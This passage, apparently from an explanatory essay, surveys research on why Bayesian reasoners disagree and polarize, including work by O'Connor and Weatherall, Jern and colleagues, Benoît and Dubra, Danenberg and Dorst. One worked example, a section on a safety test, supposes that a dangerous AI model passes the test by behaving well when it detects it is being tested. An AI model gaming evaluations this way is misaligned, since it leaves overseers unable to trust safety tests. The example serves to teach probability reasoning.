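In 1,000 such cases, Mei would expect 100 of the chemicals to be harmful. Reliable institutes would handle 80 of these and report harm in all of them, and unreliable ones would handle 20 and report harm in 10. The other 900 chemicals would be harmless, but unreliable institutes would handle 180 of them and report harm in 90. Of these 180 reports of harm, 90 would be correct and 80 would come from reliable institutes. A report of harm therefore raises Mei's probability that the chemical is harmful to 50% and lowers her probability that the institute is reliable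 to 44%. The same calculation for Jonas gives 93% and 83%.

The institute then reports that a second, unrelated chemical is harmful. Mei and Jonas both gave this a prior of 50%. Mei now trusts the institute less than Jonas does, so she moves to 72% while he moves to 91%. They read the same reports and may well want the same things, but their disagreement about the first chemical has given them different likelihoods for a report about the second.

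Mei and Jonas would keep these numbers even after explaining their reasoning to each other, but evidence about the first chemical would change them. If other researchers proved it harmful, both would raise their trust in the institute to 89% and would also agree about the second chemical.

### Scientists who discount their opponents' data

In *Scientific Polarization*, O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) simulate communities of scientists who have the same aims and share all their data, but trust one another less the more they disagree. The scientists choose between an established treatment, which works half the time, and a new one, which could work slightly more or slightly less often. It is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better. Those above 50% test it and publish the results, while the others stick with the old one and learn only from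 their colleagues.

Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill, who isn't sure that his data are sound. If *t* is the probability she gives to E after hearing the report, her new probability for a hypothesis H is

P(H | E) × *t* + P(H | not E) × (1 − *t*)

Philosophers call this Jeffrey's rule. When *t* is 1, it is the same as ordinary updating. O'Connor and Weatherall make *t* fall as the distance between Ian's and Jill's opinions grows. Beyond a certain distance, *t* equals the probability Jill gave to E before the report, so she ignores Ian completely.

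In one example, Ian gives the new treatment a 60% probability of being better and Jill gives it 30%. If it is better, it works 60% of the time. Ian tries it ten times and it works seven times, which raises his probability to 88%. If Jill trusted him fully, hers would rise to about 68%. If instead she ignores evidence from anyone whose probability is more than 50 points from hers, and partly discounts evidence from everyone closer, hers rises only to 45%. Both have moved in the right direction, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so she will discount his next result more heavily.

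Without discounting, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With discounting, half of the runs across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried ended in a permanent split, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the figures depend on the chosen settings. Discounting too mild to cause a permanent split still made consensus take two or three times as long. Stronger distrust also left more scientists believing the old treatment was better.

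Jill's rule is only partly Bayesian. O'Connor and Weatherall do not claim that it is individually rational, though they consider it a justifiable shortcut. They point out that, for any value of *t*, Bayes' rule would give the same result with suitable probabilities that Ian would report E if it had happened and if it had not. But to ignore Ian completely, Jill would have to think him exactly as likely to report seven successes whether or not he had seen them. Her only reason to distrust him is that he disagrees with her, which is a weak reason to distrust him that much.

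Jill also never uses Ian's data to judge how reliable he is, whereas Mei lost trust in the institute because it reported something she found improbable. Jill's trust depends only on how far apart her beliefs and Ian's currently are, so she would discount his results even if they supported her own view. A strict Bayesian would also consider whether his results matched those of other scientists. So the simulations show how a plausible habit can divide people with the same values, but not that ideal Bayesians would divide in the same way.

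Some distrust is useful. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research committee that selectively publicised misleading results about smoking, and scientists who trusted its evidence would have drawn the wrong conclusions. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could distrust sources whose results persistently differ from those of most other sources, instead of sources whose opinions differ from their own.

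O'Connor and Weatherall think a dispute over Lyme disease may have developed as their simulations did. Some doctors believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that long courses help. They cite studies in which macaques still tested positive after intensive treatment. Most doctors disagree, citing randomised trials in which long courses brought no benefit. Both groups want to help patients and can read the same articles. But the majority regards the minority as quacks, and the minority suspects the majority of serving the industry's interests. O'Connor and Weatherall propose that the evidence be reviewed by a neutral group that they hope both sides would trust.

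In a second paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), Weatherall and O'Connor let the simulated scientists form opinions on several unrelated questions and base their trust in one another on all of those opinions together. Factions emerge whose members agree on every question, although nobody has an ideology. Weatherall and O'Connor present the model only as a demonstration that distrust alone could produce this pattern, which observers often take as a sign of underlying values. They do not deny that values sometimes cause it.

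### A dispute over Covid mortality

Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, reject the idea that scientists may trust a colleague's judgment less merely because the colleague disagrees with them. They consider a dispute from the first months of the Covid pandemic between Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led the Covid response team at Imperial College London. The two disagreed about the infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, and about whether measures such as closing schools would greatly reduce deaths in the long run. Both men had roughly the same data, mainly from China and Italy.

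People could read such data differently depending on how many infections they think testing misses. Suppose a town has confirmed 1,000 infections and 10 deaths. Someone who thinks testing finds half of all infections will put the fatality rate at 0.5%, and someone who thinks it finds one in twenty will put it at 0.05%. More counts of the same kind won't settle the disagreement, but testing a random sample of the town for past infection might. Cocchiaro and Trpin ask whether Giesecke and Ferguson could each rationally keep his opinion after learning of the other's. They do not try to establish how the two came to disagree.

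Many philosophers would say that people should become less confident when they learn that someone equally capable disagrees with them. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45, both should become less sure of their answers. Cocchiaro and Trpin think the same applies to scientists. Even if the evidence allows more than one rational reading, the disagreement still indicates that at least one of them is inaccurate. They also don't think Ferguson could justify staying confident by saying, as he did in April 2020, that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Much of the research had not yet been peer reviewed, and the colleagues he knew may not have formed their opinions independently.

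But a scientific community benefits when some members keep pursuing rival hypotheses. Cocchiaro and Trpin therefore think standing firm is easier to justify when more evidence is on the way and when a variety of approaches helps the field. They also consider how urgent the decision is and what the scientists value, since one might favour precaution and another individual freedom. They treat the influence of these values mainly as a fact about how scientists behave, and leave open whether values affected how Giesecke and Ferguson interpreted the data. They conclude that the two men "may very well have acted epistemically rationally" in standing firm.

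That conclusion relies heavily on the benefits to science as a whole, which are a good reason to keep investigating a hypothesis but a weaker reason to keep giving it the same probability. Ferguson could have moved his estimate some way towards Giesecke's while his team carried on with the same research.

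## How the same evidence can move two Bayesians in opposite directions

Shared evidence widened the gap between Paula and Oscar, but it raised both of their probabilities. In the stranger case of *polarization*, the same evidence moves two people's probabilities for a hypothesis in opposite directions. Many psychologists have treated polarization as a sign of bad reasoning, largely because of an experiment in Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979).

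### The capital punishment experiment

Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original design and results. The psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent opinions, half in favour of capital punishment and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one which found that capital punishment deters murder and one which found that it does not. For each study, the students saw a card with the result, then a description of the method and some criticisms of it. They rated how convincing the study was, and how far their beliefs had moved, on scales from −8 to 8.

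Supporters rated the study that found deterrence 1.4 for convincingness on average, and the other study −1.8. Opponents rated them −2.1 and 0.1. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.4 points towards believing in deterrence, and opponents said they had moved 1.8 points away from it.

Lord and colleagues excused the students for trusting the study that fitted their beliefs, since anyone would doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer, but blamed them for then using the evidence, already discounted in this way, to strengthen those beliefs. In 1982 Ross and another psychologist, Anderson, wrote that polarization was "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable".

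The experiment's main weakness is that the students reported their own change of mind. Someone who says that a study strengthened her belief may only be reporting how strongly she holds it. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's opinions before and after the reading has found polarization. They repeated the original procedure with 118 people and got the same pattern of self-reports. But when they randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence. Even in the 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents moved in the same direction after seeing only a study's result.

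Other experiments also suggest that polarization is uncommon. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe polarization after mixed evidence as "real but infrequent". Bardolph and Coulson (2017), in *Belief Updating and Argument Evaluation*, had 124 students read arguments on issues such as abortion and school uniforms. The students rated arguments for their own side more highly, but their opinions still moved towards whichever side the arguments supported. Tappin and Gadsby (2019), in *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain*, cite five experiments covering more than 10,000 people and 52 political topics, in which contrary evidence never made people more confident of their original belief.

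Even if polarization is rare, it may be rational when it does happen.

### Why shared likelihoods force the same direction

Suppose two people are considering whether a hypothesis H is true, and neither is certain. They agree on the likelihood of some evidence E if H is true and on its likelihood if H is false. They must then move in the same direction, or not at all:

1. Bayes' rule multiplies both people's odds by the same likelihood ratio, *L*.
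2. If *L* is above 1, both people's odds rise. If it is below 1, both fall, and if it is exactly 1, neither changes.
3. A probability rises when its odds rise and falls when they fall, so both probabilities move the same way.

The proof also shows that two Bayesians who share their likelihoods can't meet in the middle. If a pessimist starts at 80% and an optimist at 20%, no piece of evidence can bring them both to 50%. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) point this out in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* because textbooks often treat moving apart as irrational and moving together as sensible. Any argument from shared likelihoods that makes moving apart irrational also makes meeting in the middle irrational.

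Two people can therefore polarize only if they assign different likelihoods to the evidence. Grace and Henry did so because they disagreed about how the test worked. People can also assign different likelihoods when they agree on how to read the evidence in every possible situation and disagree only about which situation they are in. Jern and colleagues imagine two people glancing at an unfinished game of chess between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

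### A safety test that a model might game

Suppose Nina and Felix both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI model is dangerous. It passes a safety test. They agree that the test may be sound or may be one that a model can game, and that this has nothing to do with whether this particular model is dangerous. They also agree on the probability of a pass in each case:

| | Test is sound | Test can be gamed |
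| --- | --- | --- |
| Model is dangerous | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Model is safe | 0.9 | 0.6 |

A sound test catches most dangerous models. If the test can be gamed, most dangerous models pass by behaving well when they detect a test. A gameable test is also cruder, so more safe models fail it by accident.

Nina is 90% sure that the test is sound, and Felix is only 10% sure. To find the likelihood of a pass, each must average over the two kinds of test:

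| | Nina | Felix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass if dangerous | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83 |
| Pass if safe | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87 | 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.63 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.31 | 1.32 |
| Posterior for danger | 24% | 57% |

The pass reassures Nina and worries Felix. With this table, anyone more than 30% sure that the test is sound will become less worried, and anyone less sure will become more worried.

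The calculation doesn't depend on what Nina and Felix want, but they need a reason to disagree about the test. If Felix has seen models game similar tests, he can tell Nina, and she may come to agree with him. If they have already shared everything they know about the test, they must have started with different priors about such tests or interpret what they know differently. An observer who asked them only about the danger would miss this difference, because they gave the same answer before the test.

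### Which relationships allow polarization

Jern and colleagues generalise the point with *Bayesian networks*, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of which others. They assume that two people agree on the diagram and on all the conditional probabilities in it, and may differ only in their priors for the variables that have no arrows leading into them.

The two people can move in opposite directions if some path from the starting variables to the evidence bypasses the hypothesis, because the likelihood of the evidence then depends on something else they disagree about. Otherwise, they must move in the same direction.

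| Arrows | Example | Can people polarize? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis → evidence | Danger affects the test result | No |
| Third variable → hypothesis → evidence | The developer's care affects the danger, which affects the result | No |
| Hypothesis → third variable → evidence | Danger affects how the model behaves, which affects the result | No |
| Hypothesis → evidence ← third variable | Danger and the soundness of the test both affect the result | Yes |
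| Hypothesis ← third variable → evidence | The size of an effect settles whether it counts as large and also affects what studies find | Yes, if the third variable has more than two values |
| Third variable → both, and hypothesis → evidence | A worldview affects the belief and also what the evidence would mean if the belief were true | Yes |

They use these networks to reinterpret the capital punishment experiment. In one version, the third variable is what most experts believe. If the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of reaching the correct result. If they are wrong, their bias reduces that chance to 50%. A supporter gives deterrence an 80% probability but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe in it. For an opponent, the two probabilities are reversed. Two conflicting studies are more likely if the experts are wrong, and both people think the experts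 probably disagree with them. The supporter therefore rises from 80% to 88%, and the opponent falls from 20% to 12%. After only one of the studies, both would have moved in the same direction, much as the students in the experiment did.

In another version of the example, no experts are biased. Deterrence has four possible strengths, from very weak to very strong, and a study usually finds the true one. If one study finds a very weak effect and another a very strong one, the two middle strengths become improbable. A supporter who had considered "very strong" six times as likely as "very weak" now puts most of their probability on those two, and goes from 80% to 85% confident that the effect is on the strong side. An opponent with the reverse prior goes from 20% to 15%.

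Jern and colleagues claim only that the results could not exclude the possibility that the students reasoned in one of these ways, because nobody had asked them what they believed about experts or the size of the effect. Their reinterpretation of a 1975 study of religious belief is less natural. In that study, believers became more certain that Jesus was the son of God after reading that church leaders had covered up evidence against it, and less religious readers became less certain. To make both reactions rational, the network includes a Christian worldview, on which true believers should expect frequent challenges to their faith, and a secular worldview, on which they should expect almost none if Christianity were true. With enough freedom to choose such assumptions, one could make many irrational changes of belief look rational.

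But polarization does not require finely tuned numbers. When the psychologists filled in the last three networks with random probabilities, two people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the network and how the psychologists chose the probabilities. These percentages don't measure how often rational people polarize in real life, because the trials were not a sample of real arguments.

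They also ran an experiment in which the participants had no reason to care about the answer. They recruited 417 people online to diagnose a patient who had one of four fictional diseases, two in each of two classes. Participants saw how common each disease was and then received two contradictory test results. In one condition, one result indicated a common disease and the other indicated a rare disease from the other class. The rational response was to dismiss the result indicating the rare disease as a probable error and become more confident that the patient's disease belonged to the same class as the common one.

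When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of participants in this condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that question, participants most often became less certain, which was incorrect. People's priors did influence how they read the evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but many individuals updated in the wrong way.

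### Why whole groups move apart

A pair like Nina and Felix is not enough to explain an experiment in which supporters as a group move one way and opponents the other. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, discuss one such experiment, which Plous published in 1991. Supporters of nuclear deterrence, who thought it made the United States safer, and opponents, who thought it made the country less safe, read about a false alarm that put American forces on heightened readiness for war. Officials caught the error within three minutes. Afterwards, both groups held their original views more strongly.

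The story is good news for someone who thinks safeguards matter most, and bad news for someone who thinks the alarm should never have gone off. But if people's opinions about safeguards were unrelated to their views on deterrence, as many pairs of people would have moved in the same direction as in opposite directions, and the two groups would not have moved apart.

Benoît and Dubra argue that earlier evidence had already divided Plous's subjects. Most of them knew about the incident before the experiment. Those who trusted safeguards had probably become supporters partly because they knew of failures that someone had caught in time. More evidence of that kind would strengthen their support.

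Nina and Felix both started at 50%, and the model's first pass moved Nina to 24% and Felix to 57%. Suppose a psychologist then meets them, classes them as an optimist and a pessimist, and shows them that the model has passed an independent run of the same test. Nina falls to 13% and Felix rises to 64%. Their earlier opinions came from interpreting the first pass in the same two ways, but the psychologist might conclude that both had twisted the new evidence to suit those opinions.

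The theory predicts that groups should not polarize when the evidence is unfamiliar, because that kind of evidence has not yet sorted people into those groups. It also predicts the most polarization among people with strong opinions, and among experts who know the same body of evidence but disagree. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarization in people's reports of their views on capital punishment, generally more among those with extreme attitudes. In an earlier draft, *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) add that the same researchers found no polarization on affirmative action when the arguments seemed unfamiliar to participants. Kuhn and Lao, however, found that strength of opinion made no difference. Benoît and Dubra acknowledge that none of these experiments tested the theory directly.

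Plous also found that people's views about safeguards predicted how their opinions changed. He thought that supporters of deterrence valued safeguards because they wanted to defend deterrence, while Benoît and Dubra think that valuing safeguards led them to support it. Plous's data fit both explanations.

Their model also includes a less obvious way for two people to polarize. Suppose some places adopt capital punishment for political reasons, and others because murder is about to rise. Murder then rises in a place that adopted it. If murder was about to rise anyway, the probability of such a rise is 72% if capital punishment deters and 80% if it doesn't. If the place acted for political reasons, the probabilities are 9% and 10%. The rise is therefore slight evidence against deterrence in both cases, and someone who sees no connection between why the place adopted capital punishment and whether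 it deters goes from 50% confidence in deterrence to 47%. But the rise is also strong evidence that murder was about to go up anyway. Someone whose earlier evidence had persuaded her that deterrence was 80% likely in that case, and 20% likely if the place acted for political reasons, would go from 50% to 71%.

Everyone in this model starts from a common prior, and people's beliefs eventually converge as more public evidence arrives.

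### Polarization on several issues at once

Bayesians may not converge if some possibilities make all the evidence equally likely. Suppose the laboratory repeats Nina and Felix's test without end, and the model passes 90% of the time. Only two of the four combinations fit that rate. Either the model is safe and the test is sound, or the model is dangerous and can game the test. Both fit equally well, so more runs can't distinguish them. Nina ends with a 10% probability of danger and Felix with 90%. They remain this far apart only because the two pass rates are exactly equal. If the rates were 90% and 89%, enough runs would show which combination was true.

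Nina and Felix polarize about the danger, while their opinions about the test end where they began. Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, proves that two Bayesians can polarize permanently on every issue they are considering. His example concerns the best policies on the economy and on immigration, each of which is either liberal or conservative. The two people start with these probabilities:

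| Best policies | Person who leans liberal | Person who leans conservative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Liberal on the economy only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on immigration only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 3/8 |

On each issue, the first person gives the liberal policy a 5/8 probability of being right, and the second gives it 3/8. They then learn that the liberal policy is either right on both issues or wrong on both, but not which. This eliminates the two middle rows. The first person's probability for the liberal policy rises to 3/4 on both issues, and the second person's falls to 1/4.

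With only two positions on each of two issues, this is essentially the only kind of public information that can polarize people permanently on both. Learning that the issues go in opposite directions cannot do it. With more positions, Danenberg finds a wider range of polarizing evidence. The evidence must leave the extremes on each issue possible while ruling out some combinations of them. It must not point decisively to high or low positions overall, or consistently pair high positions on one issue with low positions on the other. People's values may well matter in an actual dispute about which policies are best, but the same mathematics applies to two purely factual questions.

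The example also reveals a limit. Both people have doubled their probability that the conservative policy is right on *both* issues, one from 1/8 to 1/4 and the other from 3/8 to 3/4. They polarized on each issue separately but moved together on the combination. Danenberg asks whether people could polarize on combinations too:

| Where the two people must move apart | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence |
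| --- | --- | --- |
| Each issue separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also on "conservative on both" | Possible | Impossible |
| Also on "conservative on at least one" | Impossible | Impossible |

Endless evidence of the same kind eventually rules out some combinations and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Both people then give more probability to every remaining combination and less to every one ruled out. "Conservative on both" is either ruled out or not, so their probabilities for it can't move in opposite directions.

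The last row is impossible for the reason given in the same-direction proof. The person who leans liberal would have to raise her probability for "liberal on both" and lower it for "conservative on both", which requires the evidence to be more likely under the first combination than under the second. The person who leans conservative would have to do the reverse, which requires the evidence to be more likely under the second. But they agree on how likely the evidence is under each complete combination, so both updates can't happen.

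Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved a similar result in 2013 for a single issue with any finite number of ordered positions. The example of the supporter and opponent who considered four strengths of deterrence is consistent with that result, because each also raised their probability for the opposite extreme. The supporter's probability for a very weak effect, for example, rose from 10% to 13%.

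### No predictable change in one's own probability

Bayes' rule sets another limit. Dorst explains in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that a standard Bayesian's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If E is the evidence she may or may not see, then

p(H) = p(E) × p(H | E) + p(not E) × p(H | not E)

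Before the safety test, Nina and Felix could each have written down what they would think after either result:

| | Nina | Felix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a pass | 57% | 73% |
| Danger after a pass | 24% | 57% |
| Danger after a failure | 85% | 31% |
| Weighted average | 50% | 50% |

Felix thinks he will probably become more worried, but the small rise after a pass and the larger fall after a failure balance exactly when weighted by their probabilities. For the same reason, Danenberg finds that the more probable polarization is, the smaller its maximum size. Someone who is 90% sure that their probability will rise by one percentage point must allow a 10% chance that it will fall by nine.

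The rule applies only to a person's expectations about her own beliefs. Nina expects Felix's probability to fall to 46% on average, because she thinks a failure is more likely than he does. Plous could predict that supporters of deterrence would become more supportive, because he had chosen the article they would read. But if the supporters had known beforehand that they would read about a false alarm that officials caught in time, they should have updated then, before reading the article.

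Someone who becomes more confident whatever happens is therefore not following Bayes' rule. Jern and colleagues give the example of a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red after each spin, whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No choice of priors, likelihoods or third variables makes this rational for a standard Bayesian. Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that a standard Bayesian also can't foresee which way her own opinions will drift.

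## Ambiguous evidence

Real people can often foresee which way their opinions will drift. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen could do graduate work at either Oxford or Harvard. He hadn't decided whether philosophers were right to separate statements true by meaning from statements true because of the facts. He knew that most Oxford students accepted the distinction and most Harvard students rejected it, so once he chose Oxford he could predict what he would come to believe, although his choice was no evidence for or against the distinction. Dorst argues that such drift can be rational if the evidence along the way is ambiguous, by which he means that a rational person should be unsure how confident it ought to make her.

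Other writers use "ambiguous" differently. Some call a situation ambiguous when a person has no single probability for a claim, or is unsure which probability is right and dislikes being unsure. Others call a signal ambiguous when it doesn't clearly favour either side. Each usage comes with its own explanation of polarization, and each explanation drops a different part of textbook Bayesianism.

### A word with missing letters

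In Dorst's main example, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether any English word fits a string of letters and blanks. The string has a solution, as P?A?ET does (planet), if a fair coin landed heads, and no solution if it landed tails. Her probability that there is a word therefore equals her probability that the coin landed heads, which starts at 50%.

Dorst supposes that someone looking for a word finds it half the time when there is one. On the textbook view, she learns only whether she found one. If she didn't, three equally likely possibilities remain, and there is a word in only one of them, so her probability that there is a word should fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

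Dorst thinks this ignores the faint hints that a string with a solution may contain, which Haley should respond to even if she can't find the word. In his model, her probability that there is a word should rise to 2/3 if she misses one that exists and fall to 1/3 if there is none.

| What happens | Chance | Textbook posterior | Dorst's posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
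| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| She finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12, or about 58% |

If she finds the word, she knows what to think. If she doesn't, she can't be sure whether she has noticed a real hint or imagined one, so she can't tell whether her credence should be 1/3 or 2/3. If she gives up on ?E?RT and someone tells her the answer is "heart", she may well feel that she should have seen it. So her evidence is clear when she succeeds and ambiguous when she fails. On average, it should raise her credence to 58%, and she can work that out before she sees any letters.

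A textbook Bayesian will object that if Haley notices her probability is 2/3, and 2/3 is rational only when there is a word, she should conclude that there is a word. Dorst replies that she can know her probability is 2/3 and still doubt that 2/3 is the rational one.

Dorst also points out that his version of Haley is never less accurate than the textbook one, and is more accurate whenever she misses a word. The comparison may seem unfair, since his Haley responds to a clue that the textbook Haley never gets. He answers that this objection depends on assuming that anyone who can tell two situations apart at all can do so with certainty. Much of the dispute is about that assumption. It seems false of people, who constantly respond to things they aren't sure they noticed, but a defender of the textbook view can say that this is one way people fall short of the ideal.

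### What the theorem establishes

Dorst uses the *value of evidence* to distinguish rational drift from ordinary bias. An update has this value if, for any decision a person might face, she expects to do at least as well by leaving the decision to her updated probabilities as by making it now. Dorst assumes that an update can be rational exactly when it passes this test, which Haley's update does.

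He then proves that if a rational person is always certain which probabilities her evidence warrants, an update passes the test if and only if it obeys the averaging rule that stops a standard Bayesian from expecting her probabilities to shift in a particular direction. He also proves a result for updates that can leave her rationally uncertain what her evidence warrants. If such an update passes the test for any prior, it passes for infinitely many priors on which some probability can be expected to shift in a particular direction. Given his assumption about value, ambiguity is therefore necessary and sufficient for a rational shift that one can expect.

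"Expect" refers here to an average. On any one coin, Haley's probability is as likely to fall as to rise, so she can't confidently forecast the result of a single search, but the rises tend to be larger than the falls. Cohen, by contrast, could be fairly confident of where he would end up.

To get a confident forecast, Dorst has Haley repeat the task with many coins. Suppose 50 of 100 coins land heads, and she finds 25 of the 50 words. She is then certain that those 25 coins landed heads. She gives heads a probability of 2/3 for each of the 25 words she missed and 1/3 for each of the 50 strings without a word. Her average probability of heads is 58%. If she treats the coins as independent, she should be about 97% sure that more than half landed heads, although exactly half did. Thomas, who sees a solvable string only when his coin lands tails, becomes just as sure that more than half landed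 tails. Both could have predicted at the start that they would come to disagree in this way.

But this result is impossible if the value of evidence holds for the whole sequence. If Haley is 90% sure that she will end up 90% sure of something, and she trusts her final opinion with every decision, she must already be at least 81% sure of it (0.9 × 0.9), not 50%. Dorst therefore weakens the test, requiring each step to have value only for the question she cares about, which is how the searches went and how the coins landed. After each search she forgets the letters but keeps her probability, which removes her doubt about what the letters warranted. Every step now passes the weaker test, but the sequence as a whole makes her almost certain of something she first thought no more than 50% likely.

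Dorst admits that the construction is "rather baroque", and conjectures that it would fail if each step also had to have value for the question of which opinions are rational. So the theorem about expected shifts is better supported than the one about confidently predictable shifts.

### Should Haley correct for the drift?

Haley knows from the beginning that her opinion will probably end up too high, but Dorst argues that she wouldn't know where to lower it. She can't identify any particular coin that she misjudged, and if she lowered her probability for any of them, she would expect to become less accurate about that coin. She also can't assume that the coins she now has doubts about landed tails, because that would mean assuming that she had responded rationally to each string, and she is unsure whether she did.

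This reply explains why Haley can't find the error, but not why she should ignore it. At the start, she would rather write down "50%" and use that number at the end than rely on the opinion she will have by then. Dorst accepts this, and calls the situation a tragedy in which every step looks right when she takes it. A critic can say that a rational person would use the number she wrote down.

A bookmaker can also make money from Haley. He gives her 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the coin lands heads. After the search he sells it back to her for whatever she then thinks it is worth, which will be 33p, 67p or £1. The average is 58p, so she can expect to lose about 8p per coin. Dorst proves that updates like hers are safe from a guaranteed loss, but his proof covers bets whose terms are fixed in advance, and this bookmaker changes his price with her opinion. Haley could refuse to trade, but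 she would then be rejecting a price she considers fair because she distrusts her own estimate, which comes close to making the correction.

The objection seems strong for Haley, who knows the direction of the drift and almost exactly how large it will be. It is weaker for someone like Cohen, who could guess the direction but could not know how much of the change would come from good arguments.

### The experiment

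Dorst tested whether searches like these divide people. He recruited 250 English speakers online and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Everyone received evidence about four coin tosses. Some people were in Haley's position and saw solvable strings when the coin landed heads, while others were in Thomas's and saw them when it landed tails. The remaining participants saw marbles instead of letters. For half of them, an urn held one black and one coloured marble if the coin landed heads, and two coloured marbles if it landed tails. For the other half it was the reverse. A black marble reveals how the coin landed, while a coloured one is weak evidence whose strength anyone can work out. The marble groups therefore test whether people drift apart merely because they underreact to weak evidence.

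| Average probability of heads after the evidence | Clearest evidence for heads | Clearest evidence for tails | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21 |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6 |

The letters divided people significantly more than the marbles did, but they also made people more accurate. The average squared error, calculated from each group's average opinions, fell by about a third in both groups that saw letters, even as the groups moved apart.

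But people can diverge in this way without being rational. When there was no word to find, both groups stayed close to 50%, as they would if they underrated a failed search as evidence that there was no word. Dorst's explanation also requires that people who fail to find a word be more confident that one exists when it does, because they respond to hints. He predicted this in advance, and the prediction failed. Participants who reported finding nothing gave an average of 42% when a word existed and 39% when none did, a difference that could easily be chance. Many reports of finding a word looked unreliable, so he reanalyzed the data, counting any answer below 100% as a failure to find one. The averages were then 52% and 45%, a significant difference, but he had not planned that analysis. The experiment is good evidence that searching for words can polarize people, but much weaker evidence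 that Dorst's explanation is right.

### Looking for flaws in the other side's studies

People who read one study supporting their view and one opposing it usually look harder for flaws in the opposing one. According to Dorst, the philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that this can be reasonable, since nobody has time to check everything and a surprising result deserves more attention. Two people with opposite views who do this end up with different evidence, because each knows the flaws in a different study.

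Kelly thought the resulting polarization was rational only if people didn't realise how selective they had been. Someone who looks for flaws only in studies that oppose her view shouldn't be surprised to find flaws only in those studies. If she looks and finds none, she should become less sure of her view.

Dorst disagrees, because many people know that they scrutinise selectively. Scientists, for example, adopt a hypothesis and then spend years explaining away its problems. He thinks that looking for a flaw is like looking for a word. In *Why Rational People Polarize*, he imagines a reader who doubts that cutting corporate tax helps the economy, and who finds a study of five countries that cut it and then grew faster. If she discovers that the whole world was booming at the time, she knows how to interpret the study. If she finds no such explanation, there may not be one, or she may have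 missed it.

*Rational Polarization* gives a numerical example. A reader is 25% confident of a claim and examines a study that supports it. She thinks the study has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and that if there is one, she has a 50% chance of finding it. If she finds a flaw, her confidence falls to 20%. If she misses one, it should fall to about 23%, and if there is none, it should rise to about 27%. The weighted average is 24.2%, so she can expect the study to lower her confidence in the claim it supports, though by less than one percentage point.

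Dorst simulated how small shifts in opinion add up. Two groups started out 50% confident in a claim and repeatedly chose to examine whichever of two studies they expected to make them more accurate. One group was better at finding flaws in studies that opposed the claim, and the other in studies that supported it. In a run with 100 people in each group, average confidence ended at about 60% in the first group and 39% in the second. Dorst built the difference in skill into the simulation, though he cites experiments in which people were better at finding flaws in evidence against their views. The size of the split depends on how large that difference is and how quickly opinions become hard to change.

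He gives a similar account of hearing arguments from only one side. For example, someone might argue that Jack had no gun on Monday because he has a gun every weekend and Monday isn't the weekend. This argument is invalid, but it would be valid if the premise were that he has a gun only at weekends. It may be easier to recognise that the valid version works than that the invalid one doesn't. If good arguments are generally easier to recognise than bad ones, a person who hears arguments for a claim can expect to become more confident in it, even knowing that some of them will be bad. In another simulation based on this assumption, two groups who heard opposite sides ended at about 65% and 33%.

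This can happen to people who want the same outcomes, but they must end up with different evidence, even if they read the same studies. Dorst says that Haley and Thomas could reduce their disagreement, though not eliminate it, by telling each other which words they had found. People who have argued about a subject for years would have to recall thousands of such details. He also notes that the disagreement would vanish, as in Aumann's theorem, if Haley and Thomas each knew the other's exact opinions and knew that both had been rational, but in his model they don't know even that they themselves have been rational.

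### Sets of probabilities

A person who knows almost nothing about a new kind of system may feel that any single probability of danger would be too precise. Some philosophers and statisticians instead represent her uncertainty by a set of probabilities, such as everything from 10% to 90%. When she gets new evidence, she applies Bayes' rule to each probability in the set.

This can have an odd consequence called *dilation*, which Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied in 1993. Suppose a laboratory knows whether the system is dangerous, but tosses a fair coin before reporting. It reports the truth if the coin lands heads and the opposite if it lands tails. Before the report, every member of her set gives heads a probability of 50%. Then the laboratory reports "dangerous".

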